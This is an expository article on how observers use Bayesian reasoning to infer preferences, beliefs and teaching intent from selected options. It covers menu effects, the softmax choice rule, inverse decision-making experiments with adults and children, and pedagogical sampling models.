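# What selected options reveal about the person who selected them: pedagogical reasoning and learning from others' choices

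## Presenters, choosers and observers: the inference and its parts

People often choose from, or learn from, a set of things that someone else has selected. A restaurant prints a short list of dishes, and a teacher works through a few of the many examples that would fit the lesson. Anyone who sees the selection can infer what the person who made it wanted and believed, and sometimes a fact about the world that the person knew. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied these inferences, mostly with probabilistic models in which an observer considers which goals and beliefs would have made the selection likely.

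An early example comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's book *Games and Decisions* (1957). A man in an unfamiliar city walks into a modest restaurant, and the waiter offers him salmon or a more expensive steak. He would order steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he doesn't trust this kitchen to cook one well, so he orders the salmon. The waiter then returns and apologises for not mentioning that the kitchen also has fried snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak. In his experience, only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs, and a good restaurant is less likely to ruin a steak.

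The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, added cases in which the chooser learns something from the extra option about the person offering it. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell one of them. A man asks a woman he met a few hours ago whether she would like a cup of coffee with him, and she accepts rather than going home. He then mentions that she could smoke marijuana with him instead if she prefers. She now turns down both offers and goes home, because she cares what sort of person she drinks coffee with and has just learned something about him.

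### Why the diner is not irrational

Both choosers violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle that seems almost undeniable. It holds that adding a third option should not reverse a preference between the first two. By this principle, a man who prefers salmon to steak should still prefer it whatever else is on the menu.

Economists have several exact versions of this idea. One, Chernoff's condition, compares a set of options A with a larger set B that contains everything in A. If someone picks x and rejects y when offered A, they must not pick y when offered B. The diner breaks this condition because he picks salmon (x) over steak (y) when those are the only options, but picks steak when the menu adds snails and frog's legs. The woman breaks it too, with coffee as x and going home as y. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list four standard conditions for consistent choice,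 of which Chernoff's is the weakest, so anyone who breaks it also breaks the stricter ones, including the rule that a person's picks must all fit a single ranking of the options.

Neither person acted foolishly, though. Both before and after the waiter's apology, the diner prefers a well-cooked steak to salmon, and salmon to a spoiled steak. The independence principle compares two choices as though the chooser knew the same things both times, but the diner had changed his estimate of the kitchen before making his second choice.

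Not every reversal of this kind comes from new information. Sen also imagined a guest offered a fruit tray with several pears and one apple. The guest takes a pear because it is impolite to take the last fruit of its type. He would have taken an apple had there been two, though he would have learned nothing about apples from the second one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate the two kinds of case by asking whether one can state what the chooser cares about without mentioning the menu. The diner cares about the quality of the steak, which one can describe without knowing what else is on offer; he uses the menu only as evidence of that quality. The guest cares about not taking the last fruit of its type, which depends on what else is on the tray. Someone who saw only the diner's two orders, or only the guest's two choices of fruit, could not tell which explanation applied.

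A common defence of the consistency conditions is that they were only ever meant to cover changes of menu that don't affect the chooser's information about the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, some theorists have dismissed counterexamples of this sort on that ground. Luce and Raiffa attached much the same proviso to their own axiom. But according to the same note, it may be hard to say which changes of menu are harmless without using criteria of the same type as the conditions themselves.

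Another way to remove the inconsistency is to redescribe the options. If "steak in a place that serves snails" and "steak in a place that may not" are two different things to order, the diner never reverses a preference. Bhattacharyya and colleagues build a general framework that does this, but they concede that Sen's main point still holds. Sen had argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. To decide that the snails make it a different steak, one must already know that the diner worries about the cooking. If a theorist could split options wherever it was convenient, any behaviour would count as consistent.

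Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *Rationality, External Norms and the Epistemic Value of Menus*, survey replies to Sen and use the phrase "epistemic value of a menu" for the information it may convey to the person choosing from it. Economists saw this value mainly as a difficulty because it spoiled an otherwise tidy test of rationality. A psychologist who wants to know how people learn from one another has to explain it, which requires some account of how the menu came about.

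### Who selects, and for whom

The stories so far involve three roles. The presenter is the person or system that decides which options or examples another person sees. The chooser picks one option from a set. The observer infers goals or beliefs from a selection. One person can hold more than one role. The diner is a chooser when he orders, and an observer when he infers from the snails what kind of kitchen the restaurant has. The waiter might be an observer too, if he concludes from the order that his customer likes steak.

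What an observer can learn depends on who selected what, and for whom. Suppose first that someone picks from options that were already there. A diner who hears a man at the next table order steak, and knows roughly what else he could have had, learns something about the man's tastes. The diner learns nothing about him from the menu itself, because he did not write it.

By contrast, when someone assembles a set of options for another person, like the man who offers coffee or marijuana, the whole set is the evidence, including what is missing from it. A chooser who assumes that the presenter chose the options with a goal in mind (the intentional selection assumption) can infer that goal from them before picking one.

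A teacher selects examples to strengthen a learner's belief in the right hypothesis, and will pass over true examples that would confuse the learner. Researchers call this pedagogical sampling.

*Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, uses a story to show that very similar behaviour can teach an onlooker more or less depending on the reasons behind it. You live in Paris and are looking for the best coffee in the city. Some way from home, you see an obvious tourist buy a coffee at one café and look down at his cup. Véronique, who lives in your neighbourhood, does the same at another café. Madeleine, another neighbour, buys hers at a third café, notices you, and nods at the coffee. The tourist probably chose his café at random, so his purchase is very weak evidence. Véronique is a local and may have come all this way for the coffee, though she may also have been short of time.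 Madeleine has let you know that she is there for the coffee, so her café is the best bet, followed by Véronique's. You could still be wrong, since Madeleine may have poor taste in coffee.

### Bayes' rule

The usual way to make such reasoning exact is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that describes how evidence should change a belief. In words, the observer's belief in an explanation after seeing the evidence is proportional to how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true, multiplied by how plausible the explanation was beforehand. For selections it takes this form:

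P(goal, beliefs | selection) ∝ P(selection | goal, beliefs) × P(goal, beliefs)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The left-hand side is the posterior, which is what the observer believes about the selector after seeing the selection. The last term is the prior, which is what the observer believed before seeing it. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that a person with this goal and these beliefs would have made this selection. To turn the products into probabilities, the observer divides each one by the sum of the products for all the explanations considered.

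The diner reasons the same way, but he is inferring the quality of the kitchen instead of somebody's goal. Suppose, for illustration, that he thinks half of all unfamiliar restaurants are good, and that 30% of good ones and 3% of poor ones serve snails. The products are 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 for a good kitchen and 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 for a poor one. Dividing the first by their sum gives a 91% probability that the kitchen is good.

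The diner's order depends on both this belief and his utilities, which are numbers for how much he values each outcome. Suppose that, with prices already counted in, the salmon has a utility of 6, a good steak 10 and a ruined steak 0. Before he hears of the snails, the steak's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he orders the salmon. Afterwards it is about 9.1, so he switches to the steak. His utilities stay the same, so the switch that looked like a change of taste comes entirely from the change in his beliefs.

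### The softmax choice rule

An observer who watches a chooser has to run this in the other direction, from the order back to the utilities. For that the observer needs a likelihood, some rule for how often a person with given utilities picks each option. It would be too strict to assume that people always take whatever is best for them. A single odd choice would then rule out an explanation for good, though people get distracted, make mistakes, and sometimes just fancy a change. Most of the models therefore use the softmax choice rule, which gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility times a consistency parameter, usually written β:

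P(choose option i) = exp(β × Uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × Uⱼ)

Uᵢ is the utility of option i, and the sum in the denominator runs over every option in the set. When β is zero, the chooser picks at random. As β grows, the chooser becomes more likely to pick the best option.

Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition* gives an example in which β is effectively 1 and the utilities of several fruits add up. Rue can have a peach, an apple and an orange together, or a banana alone. Jules can have a peach alone, or an apple, an orange and a banana together. Both take the option with the peach. The question is which of them likes peaches more.

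If every fruit is worth 1 to Jules, the peach alone has a utility of 1 and the other three together have 3, so she picks the peach with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(3)), or about 0.12. If a peach is worth 4 to her and the other fruits 1 each, the utilities are 4 and 3, and the probability rises to 0.73. For Rue, the same two assumptions give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.99, so her choice was very likely under either one.

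If an observer initially thought the two suppositions equally plausible, Bayes' rule raises the probability that Jules is a peach lover from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 86%. For Rue, the probability rises only from 50% to 53%. Jules's choice is informative because she gave up three pieces of fruit to get her peach. Psychologists call this inverse decision-making, which means inferring preferences by working out which ones would have made the observed choice likely. The result depends on the suppositions allowed. Jern notes that Jules may have made a mistake, and the model leaves out many other reasons to want one fruit rather than three.

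### The assumed process of selection

Bayes' rule is the same for a pick, an assembled menu and a lesson, and in principle the observer's prior can be too. The likelihood differs because it contains the observer's assumption about how the selection was made. For a pick from a given set, the observer compares the chosen option with the ones the chooser passed over. For an assembled menu, the observer compares whole sets, asking how likely a presenter with a particular goal was to offer these options and not others. For a lesson, the observer must ask what a teacher would show someone who will draw conclusions from it, so the likelihood of an example depends on what the learner would infer from it.

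Shafto and colleagues use a box with two buttons and a light to show how much this term matters. Bob presses both buttons at once and the light comes on. Button A alone may turn on the light, button B alone may do so, or the light may need both. If the learner ignores why Bob pressed both buttons, all three explanations fit equally well and each keeps a probability of one third.

Now suppose the learner assumes that Bob knows how the box works and wants the light on. If the light needs both buttons, he has to press both. If A alone would do, he could press A or press both, and if he has no preference, the softmax rule gives each option a probability of one half. The same goes for B. The likelihood of Bob pressing both buttons is therefore 1 if the light needs both and one half under each of the other explanations, which gives posteriors of 50%, 25% and 25%. After a single press, the learner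 has begun to favour one explanation purely by considering what else Bob might have done.

If Bob first catches the learner's eye and is clearly demonstrating, the conclusion is even stronger. A teacher who knew that A was enough would press only A, because pressing both would leave the learner guessing. The likelihood of a double press under "A alone" or "B alone" is therefore almost zero, and the learner can be nearly sure that the light needs both buttons. This inference depends on Bob actually teaching. If he had merely leaned on the box with both hands, a learner who took it for a lesson would be almost certain that the light needs both buttons, when the probability should be only one in three.

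## What a pick from a known set reveals about the chooser

A pick from an existing set is the simplest selection to interpret, provided the observer can see the other options. Jules's peach was an example. The observer starts with a prior over the chooser's utilities, uses a choice rule to calculate how probable the pick was under each possibility, and combines the two by Bayes' rule to get the posterior.

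Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either the chooser likes x, which then has a utility of 2 while everything else has 0, or she is indifferent and every option has a utility of 0. The observer thinks both equally likely at first, and the consistency parameter is 1. In the softmax rule, an option with a utility of 2 has a weight of exp(2), or about 7.39, and an option with a utility of 0 has a weight of 1. If she picks x from two options, the probability of that pick was 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88 if she likes x, and 0.50 if she is indifferent. The posterior for "likes x" is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 0.64. The same sum for sets of other sizes gives these figures:

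| Options in the set | Probability of picking x if she likes it | Probability of picking x if she is indifferent | Posterior for "likes x" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

Picking x is informative when there are other options because an indifferent person might have taken one of them instead. If x is the only option, she will pick it whatever she likes, so the observer learns nothing. As the set grows, the probability of picking x falls whether she likes x or is indifferent, but it falls faster if she is indifferent. Someone who likes x this much will still sometimes take something else, and more often from a large set, so a single pick can't raise the posterior probability that she likes x above 0.88, however many alternatives she rejects.

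It also matters what the rejected options contained. Suppose she takes a bag holding candies x and a over a bag holding x and b, and the utilities of the candies add up. The probability of her pick is

exp(uₓ + uₐ) / [exp(uₓ + uₐ) + exp(uₓ + u_b)] = exp(uₐ) / [exp(uₐ) + exp(u_b)]

The utility of x cancels out, so her pick is evidence about a and b but not about x, even though she got an x.

### Ranking forty-seven choices

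In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested whether people reason this way. They gave 85 undergraduates 47 cards, each showing another person's choice from between one and five options. The chosen option always included an item X. The items were pieces of candy for 43 of the students and electric shocks to different parts of the body for the other 42. The students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X or, for shocks, could tolerate it.

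In the candy version, the highest-ranked card showed someone taking one piece of X over a bag of four other candies. A card showing someone taking X and three other candies over one piece of something else ranked much lower, since nearly anyone would make that choice. The inverse model ordered the cards by the average utility of X in the posterior, and the researchers did not adjust it to fit the students' answers. The rank correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 means the orders are identical. Replacing the softmax rule with the probit rule, which makes a different assumption about the hidden influences on a choice, gave 0.97 and 0.90.

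The researchers also tried using only part of Bayes' rule. One model ordered the cards by how probable the pick would have been if X were the person's favourite. It did badly for candy, with a correlation of −0.51, because it ranked cards highly when the person had only one bag to take. (The second column of the table above has the same defect, since its figures fall as the evidence gets stronger.) Another model ordered the cards by how improbable the pick was overall. It did better, at 0.74, but still made some large errors. For example, a pick from four bags that all contain X is fairly improbable, but it gives the observer no evidence about whether X is the favourite.

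The inverse model made one clearly wrong prediction in the candy version. It treated cards with a single bag and cards with X in every bag as equally uninformative, but the students ranked the single-bag cards lower. Jern and colleagues suggest that a single bag makes it obvious that nobody chose anything.

### The feature-based rivals

Older theories in social psychology have no model of choice. Correspondent inference theory, which Edward Jones and Keith Davis published in 1965, offers principles that link features of a choice directly to a conclusion about the chooser. For instance, if only one lunch box contains an aubergine sandwich, taking that box is good evidence that the chooser likes aubergine. The principles are sensible, but the theory has no complete list of them and no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

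To test this approach fairly, Jern and colleagues listed ten features, such as how many items the person took, how many they passed up, and whether X was in every option. They fitted a weight to each feature using some of the cards and tested the result on the rest. Over 500 random splits, the feature model's correlation on the held-back cards averaged 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for the inverse model. A fitting method that guards against using too many features raised the feature model's averages to 0.85 for candy and 0.88 for shocks, nearly matching the inverse model for shocks.

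For 13 of the 41 students in the candy analysis, all ten features combined did no better than the inverse model. But for 21 of the 39 in the shock analysis, a single feature did better than the inverse model, though which feature differed between students. The case for inverse decision-making is therefore much stronger for things people want than for things they would rather avoid, possibly because people treat losses differently from gains, which the model does not allow for.

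The two approaches may be compatible. Jern, Lucas and Kemp acknowledged in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier report of the ranking task, that people might use features as a shortcut to carry out an inference that the inverse model describes more abstractly.

### Newtson's unexplained result

Conflicts between principles were a problem for the older theories. In 1974 the psychologist Darren Newtson tested two of these principles. One holds that the fewer things someone gets with their choice, the surer an observer can be that they wanted a particular one. The other holds that the more things they give up, the surer the observer can be. In one comparison the two principles conflicted, and people gave more weight to what the person got, which Newtson could not explain.

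Jern and colleagues repeated his six comparisons with candy and added two of their own, with 20 online participants for each. In the conflicting case, Lee chooses a bag with X and A, leaving one bag with B and C and another with D and E. Rachel chooses a bag with only X, leaving one bag with C and another with E. Lee gives up four candies and Rachel gives up two, but participants judged that Rachel liked X more, as the model predicts.

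A small calculation shows where the prediction comes from. Suppose each candy is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 to the person choosing, and the consistency parameter is again 1. Before their preferences are known, Lee and Rachel each have a one in three chance of picking the bag they did. If X is worth 2 to Rachel, her chance rises to 0.51. If X is worth 2 to Lee, his rises only to 0.48, because his choice depends less on whether he likes X. Even if he likes X, he might like both candies in another bag, and he might pick his own bag because he likes A. The posterior probability that X is worth 2 is therefore 77% for Rachel and 73% for Lee.

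In the 2017 paper, people's lean towards Rachel was statistically significant (p = 0.010). In *Decision factors that support preference learning*, an earlier report of the same eight comparisons, Jern and Kemp also concluded that what someone gets counts for more than what they give up. Neither report provides much evidence of how large the differences between the comparisons were.

### Noisy choosers and repeated picks

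Under the softmax rule, repeated picks strengthen the evidence about what someone likes. With the numbers used above, the posterior for "likes x" rises to 0.64 after one pick of x over y, 0.76 after two and 0.85 after three. If the observer instead assumed that people always pick the best option, picks after the first would add nothing, because someone who took x over y once would always do so again.

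Jern and colleagues gave 30 people eight pairs of choices on which the perfect-chooser model predicts a tie. In all eight, the average judgement favoured the choice that the softmax model treats as stronger evidence. People apparently allow for reasons they can't see, such as a wish for variety or a worry about calories. They probably wouldn't do so for every choice, since few observers would expect someone offered $10 or $20 to sometimes take the $10.

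A single pick is a poor guide to how strong a preference is, so repeated picks are useful. The time someone takes to decide may help too. *It's not all about choices*, a conference abstract, describes a laboratory study in which 46 people watched others choose between ways of dividing money. Even when the observers saw only how long each decision took, they learned something about the dividers' preferences, though much less than an ideal Bayesian could have learned from the times.

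Under the softmax rule, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is in the set, which is a form of the independence principle. This causes a problem when the rejected options are near copies of each other. If a commuter drives when she could have taken a red bus, the posterior that she likes driving is 0.64. If the bus company then paints half its buses blue, she turns down two options and the posterior rises to 0.70, even though she has given up nothing new. Jern and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and point out that the probit rule can avoid it by letting the observer treat the two buses as substitutes.

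### Which choices people want to see

If people understand that the rejected options are what make a choice informative, they should be able to tell in advance which choices are worth seeing. In *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, Hurwitz and Schachner asked participants to learn about a stranger who had chosen one object from each of two sets. Both choices were hidden, and participants decided which one to reveal.

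They preferred to see the choice from the larger set, and they preferred a set whose objects differed in style to one whose objects differed only in colour. In a second experiment, they judged a set more informative when every object in it worked than when some did not. This fits the model well, because a broken lamp makes the set larger without giving the stranger much of an alternative.

### Children and the squirrel

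Young children are sensitive to the rejected options too. Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman (2010) showed three- and four-year-olds a puppet called Squirrel, who looked into a box and took out five toys of the same kind, such as red discs. The box held only red discs for one group of children, half red discs and half blue flowers for a second group, and only 18% red discs for a third. Each child was then shown a disc, a flower and a yellow cylinder, and picked the one they thought Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with new toys the second time.

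*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) reports that, on average, the children chose the same toy as Squirrel 0.96 times out of two when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when that toy made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it was rare. All the children saw Squirrel take five discs, but the boxes differed in how likely he was to do that by chance. If he picked at random, he would take five discs from the first box every time, from the half-and-half box once in 32 attempts, and from the third box about once in 5,300.

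Lucas and colleagues applied essentially the same model that Jern and colleagues later tested on adults, and its predictions came close to the children's choices. The main difference was in the first group, where the children leaned slightly towards the disc although the picks are uninformative under the model. The lean was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. It could also be a reasonable inference, because Squirrel might have left the toys alone. Adding that unseen option to the model improved the fit. If this explanation is right, the lean should disappear when the children know that Squirrel has to take something.

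Children may also infer how strong a preference is. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment, then unpublished, in which 31 preschoolers watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over C seven times out of ten. The puppet never chose between A and B. Although it had picked B more often, 86% of the children inferred that it preferred A to B, apparently because it had picked A more consistently.

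All of this assumes that the child thinks tastes can differ, which children may have to learn. Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) had an adult show delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then hold out a hand for food. Only about one in eight of the 14-month-olds' offers were broccoli, compared with 69% of the 18-month-olds'. Lucas and colleagues explain the change as a reasonable response to evidence. On their account, a child whose family mostly likes the same foods has little reason at first to think tastes differ, because the simpler theory that everyone likes the same things predicts most of what the child sees. As the child sees more exceptions, the theory that tastes differ becomes the better explanation. Their simulations matched the infants' behaviour better when they started with a 90% prior in favour of the simpler theory. The explanation therefore fits the results,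 but testing it would require a record of the disagreements that individual children had seen.

### Inferring what the chooser knew

So far, the observer has known what the chooser knew and has had to infer only the chooser's utilities. The same method works in reverse when the observer knows what someone is trying to do, because the person's picks are then evidence of what they could see.

Jern and Kemp (2011) devised a game for this in *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams*. A machine shows two different shapes from a set of three, one in Box 1 and one in Box 2. The player then picks one of the three shapes for Box 3 and earns 10 points for each of the machine's shapes that differs from the pick. A card laid over the machine hides Boxes 1 and 2, only Box 1, or neither from the player. Fifteen students saw the shapes from ten rounds of someone else's game, but not the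 card. After each round, they judged which card the player had.

Suppose that players always pick the best shape they can, given what they see. A player who sees both boxes always completes a set of three different shapes. One who sees only Box 2 avoids its shape and guesses between the other two, succeeding half the time, and one who sees neither box succeeds a third of the time. If the three cards were equally likely at first, then after one success the probabilities that the player saw both boxes, only Box 2, or neither are about 55%, 27% and 18%. After ten straight successes, the observer can be more than 99% sure that the player saw both. A pick that matches Box 1 rules out the card that hides nothing, because a player who saw that shape would not have picked it. Only the card that hides both boxes is possible if the pick matches Box 2.

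The students' judgements had a correlation of 0.95 with these calculations. The correlation was 0.45 for a purely logical model, whose estimates changed only when an outcome ruled out a card, because the students became more confident with each success even though any of the three cards could have produced it. A model that learned which boxes went together, without assuming that the player was trying to score, reached 0.86. One of its faults was that its estimates did not change after the first round, when the students had already begun to favour the player who saw everything.

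Here the perfect-chooser assumption did better than a noisy rule in which players pick shapes in proportion to their expected points, which had a correlation of only 0.61. The candy result was the opposite, probably because the tasks differed. The game had one obvious aim and the students had played it themselves, so there was little room for hidden reasons. Even so, when a long record contained a single match with Box 2, several students wondered whether the player had made a mistake.

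In a second experiment, Jern and Kemp used the same three patterns of outcomes but asked what the player valued instead of what the player knew. The perfect-chooser model again fitted best, with a correlation of 0.92. So an observer can use the same record of play to infer either the player's knowledge or the player's values, if the observer already knows the other.

Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger found that four- and five-year-olds could also tell what other people knew from their behaviour, even when the experimenters had matched the people's actions and superficial cues.

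### Inferring intentions towards other people

When a choice affects someone else, the options the chooser passed up may show whether they meant well. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this with real money, using small versions of the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer offers a way to divide a sum, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything.

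In all four versions, the proposer could keep 8 points and give the responder 2, but the alternative differed. When the proposer could have split the points evenly, 44% of responders rejected the 8–2 offer. When the alternative was to keep 2 and give away 8, 27% rejected it. When the second option was also 8–2, leaving the proposer no real choice, 18% rejected it, and when the alternative was to keep all 10, 9% did.

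The responders seem to have judged each offer against its alternative. If they had cared only about the final amounts, they would have treated these offers alike, since rejecting any of them forfeits 2 points and leaves both players with nothing. Keeping 8 looks greedy when the alternative was an even split, and fairly decent when it was keeping everything. When the alternative was to give away 8, proposers who kept 8 were declining to be very generous but were not necessarily being unkind, and the rejection rate fell between the other two. The 18% turned down an offer that the proposer could not have avoided, so some people must object to the unequal result itself. This account of the responders' reasoning is inferred from their choices, since the experiment did not record what they thought of the proposer.

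Observers can draw several such conclusions at once. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports a study of a television game in which two players each decide whether to share a pot of money or try to take it all. From one player's single decision, people judged how much the player cared about money, fairness and reputation, and what the player expected the other player to do. Their judgements were consistent with each other and close to those of an inverse model. The study doesn't show whether they were right about the player, because the scenarios were made up.

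### One pick, many explanations

In the candy experiments the observer knew what the chooser believed, and in the shape game the observer knew either the player's aim or what the player could see. Outside the laboratory, observers are usually uncertain about both what a chooser believes and what they want. The diner who ordered salmon shows that this is a serious problem. He valued a good steak at 10 and thought there was an even chance of getting one, so he expected 5 from the steak and 6 from the salmon. A second diner who is certain the steak will be good, but values a good steak at only 5, also expects 5 from it.

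The two men have different tastes and beliefs, but the softmax rule gives them exactly the same probability of ordering salmon, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from any number of salmon orders in that restaurant. An observer who assumes that the diner trusts the kitchen will conclude that he isn't fond of steak, and will be wrong about the first man. To distinguish the two men, the observer needs to see a choice for which the explanations make different predictions, such as an order in a restaurant that everyone trusts.

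People's choices can also result from mistakes. Someone who wishes to quit smoking may still smoke every day and regret it. An observer who assumes that people depart from their preferences only through random error will conclude, after seeing this choice enough times, that the person prefers to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to avoid such conclusions by inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together.

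The bias they modelled is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value is divided by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how strong the discounting is. With k at 1 and the delay in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 today and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the same person plans to wait for the $110. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100. People who foresee this change and plan around it are called "sophisticated", and those who don't foresee it are called "naive".

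Evans and colleagues put such people on a street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop just before she gets there, and goes in. If she had set out for a donut, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. Her route makes sense if she is naive and values the café more than a donut, but not by enough to walk past the shop. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the tempting branch, as a sophisticated planner would.

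If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut, and settled for the café. The model gives a probability to every combination of utilities, beliefs, discounting and random error, so it can represent both this explanation and the earlier one, as well as how their parts depend on each other. If Beth was confident that the noodle shop was open, her route implies that she likes noodles a good deal, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence either way about noodles.

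The gain is clearest over several trips. In one test, the same person went to a donut shop twice and to the café once, taking the long way round on the café trip. A model without the bias infers a preference for donuts and treats the café trip as chance. The model with the bias gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% said the café. The two figures are close, but the second has a margin of error of 7 points either way, so it's consistent with an even split. It does show that people don't simply count visits, which would favour the donuts two to one.

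In two other experiments, the favoured explanation depended on what else the observer knew. When participants had already seen the person go to the café twice and knew that the person was well informed, they rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Without that background, false beliefs and ordinary preferences scored higher than temptation, both in participants' ratings and in the model. Temptation explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, so it is a less likely explanation before other evidence is considered.

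These results depend on many assumptions. Evans and colleagues had to decide beforehand which biases a person might have, and any bias they left out would still look like a preference or random error. They assumed that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and they set the range of values that each quantity could take. The figure of 0.59 depends on the prior for random error, and it rises if that prior makes large errors less likely. They also treated what a person would want without discounting as the true preference, which makes Alice's donut a lapse, though someone could argue that she enjoyed it. They acknowledge that they measured success by agreement with human judges. That was reasonable for a familiar errand on a small map, but it could not reveal errors that the judges and the model shared.

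## How learners read examples that a teacher selected

When someone chooses an example to show a learner, the choice is evidence about both the concept and the person who chose it. How much the learner can conclude depends on how that person made the choice.

Suppose an unfamiliar word applies either to object a alone (hypothesis 1) or to both a and b (hypothesis 2), and the learner thinks these equally likely. Someone shows the learner object a and correctly says that the word applies to it. The learner's probability for hypothesis 1 should then stay at 1/2, rise to 2/3 or come close to 1, depending on how the person picked object a.

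### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) distinguish three ways of picking an example. In weak sampling, someone picks an object at random from all those available and then says whether it belongs to the concept. With n objects, the probability of picking any particular one is 1/n, whatever the concept is. A person who points at random to a or b will point to a half the time under either hypothesis, so the learner's belief in hypothesis 1 stays at 1/2. Such examples can only rule hypotheses out. If someone who is thinking of cats points at a desk and says "no", the learner knows that the concept isn't "furniture", but a vast number of other concepts are still possible.

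In strong sampling, someone picks an example at random from within the concept, so each object in a concept h has a probability of 1/|h| of being picked, where |h| is the number of objects in h. Suppose hypothesis 1 contains only object a, and hypothesis 2 contains a and one other object. The person was certain to pick a if hypothesis 1 is true, but had only an even chance of picking it if hypothesis 2 is true. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3, once a has been picked. Strong sampling favours small concepts because a large concept offers many other examples that the person could have shown.

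In pedagogical sampling, a teacher picks the example to help the learner. A teacher who wants to convey hypothesis 2 has a good reason to show b, since b rules out hypothesis 1 and a doesn't. If the teacher shows a instead, the learner can infer from b's absence that the word probably doesn't apply to b.

Assumptions about sampling can even affect whether learning is possible. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can identify a language from example sentences if the range of possible languages is broad enough. In *Learning from others*, Shafto and colleagues point out that Gold's proof lets an adversary choose the sentences. In 1969, James Horning found that the problem is considerably easier when the sentences arrive at random.

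### Three matching objects

Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum (2007), in *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning*, tested whether people learning a word take into account who picked the examples. Zsoldos and Király (2025) describe the version with children in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*. When a teacher gave a new name to three identical objects, the children applied it only to other objects with exactly the same properties. When the children picked the objects themselves, they applied the name to a broader category, even if the three they picked were identical.

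Strong sampling explains the difference. Suppose the narrow category contains 5 objects and the broad one 15. If a teacher draws one example at random from the right category, any given object in the narrow category is three times as likely to be drawn if the word has the narrow meaning (1/5 against 1/15). With three such examples the ratio is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, because a teacher of the broad meaning would probably have shown some variety. But a child who doesn't know the word might pick three objects from the narrow category whatever the word means, so the child's choice is no evidence for the narrow meaning.

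The number of examples also matters, as this calculation implies. In related experiments by Xu and Tenenbaum, people applied a word more broadly after one example than after three. Neither result shows that learners think of the teacher as helpful, because learners only have to assume that the teacher knows the word and shows things it applies to.

### The two equations

To model a helpful teacher, Shafto and colleagues use a pair of equations, one for each side:

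P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here d is the example, or set of examples, and h is a hypothesis about the concept. In the first equation, the teacher is more likely to show an example the more it would make the learner believe the right hypothesis. This is a softmax choice rule, in which the utility of an example is the logarithm of the learner's resulting belief and α is the consistency parameter. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's probability of selecting the example as the likelihood.

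The two equations depend on each other because the teacher has to know what the learner would conclude, which depends on what the learner expects the teacher to show. One way to solve them, called fixed-point iteration, is to start with a simple guess about the teacher, work out what the learner would believe and what a teacher would then show, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

Take the word from before, with α at 1, and start with a learner who assumes strong sampling. After seeing a, this learner gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 2/3 and hypothesis 2 a probability of 1/3. After seeing b, the learner would be certain of hypothesis 2. A teacher of hypothesis 2 therefore gives a a weight of 1/3 and b a weight of 1, and shows a with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 1/4. A teacher of hypothesis 1 can only show a. A learner who expects teachers to behave like this, and sees a, believes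 hypothesis 1 with probability 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 4/5. Further rounds give these figures:

| Rounds of teacher and learner reasoning | Probability that a teacher of hypothesis 2 shows a | Learner's belief in hypothesis 1 after seeing a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strong sampling) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

The learner's belief tends to 1 as the rounds continue, because the teacher has not shown b and a teacher of hypothesis 2 almost certainly would have.

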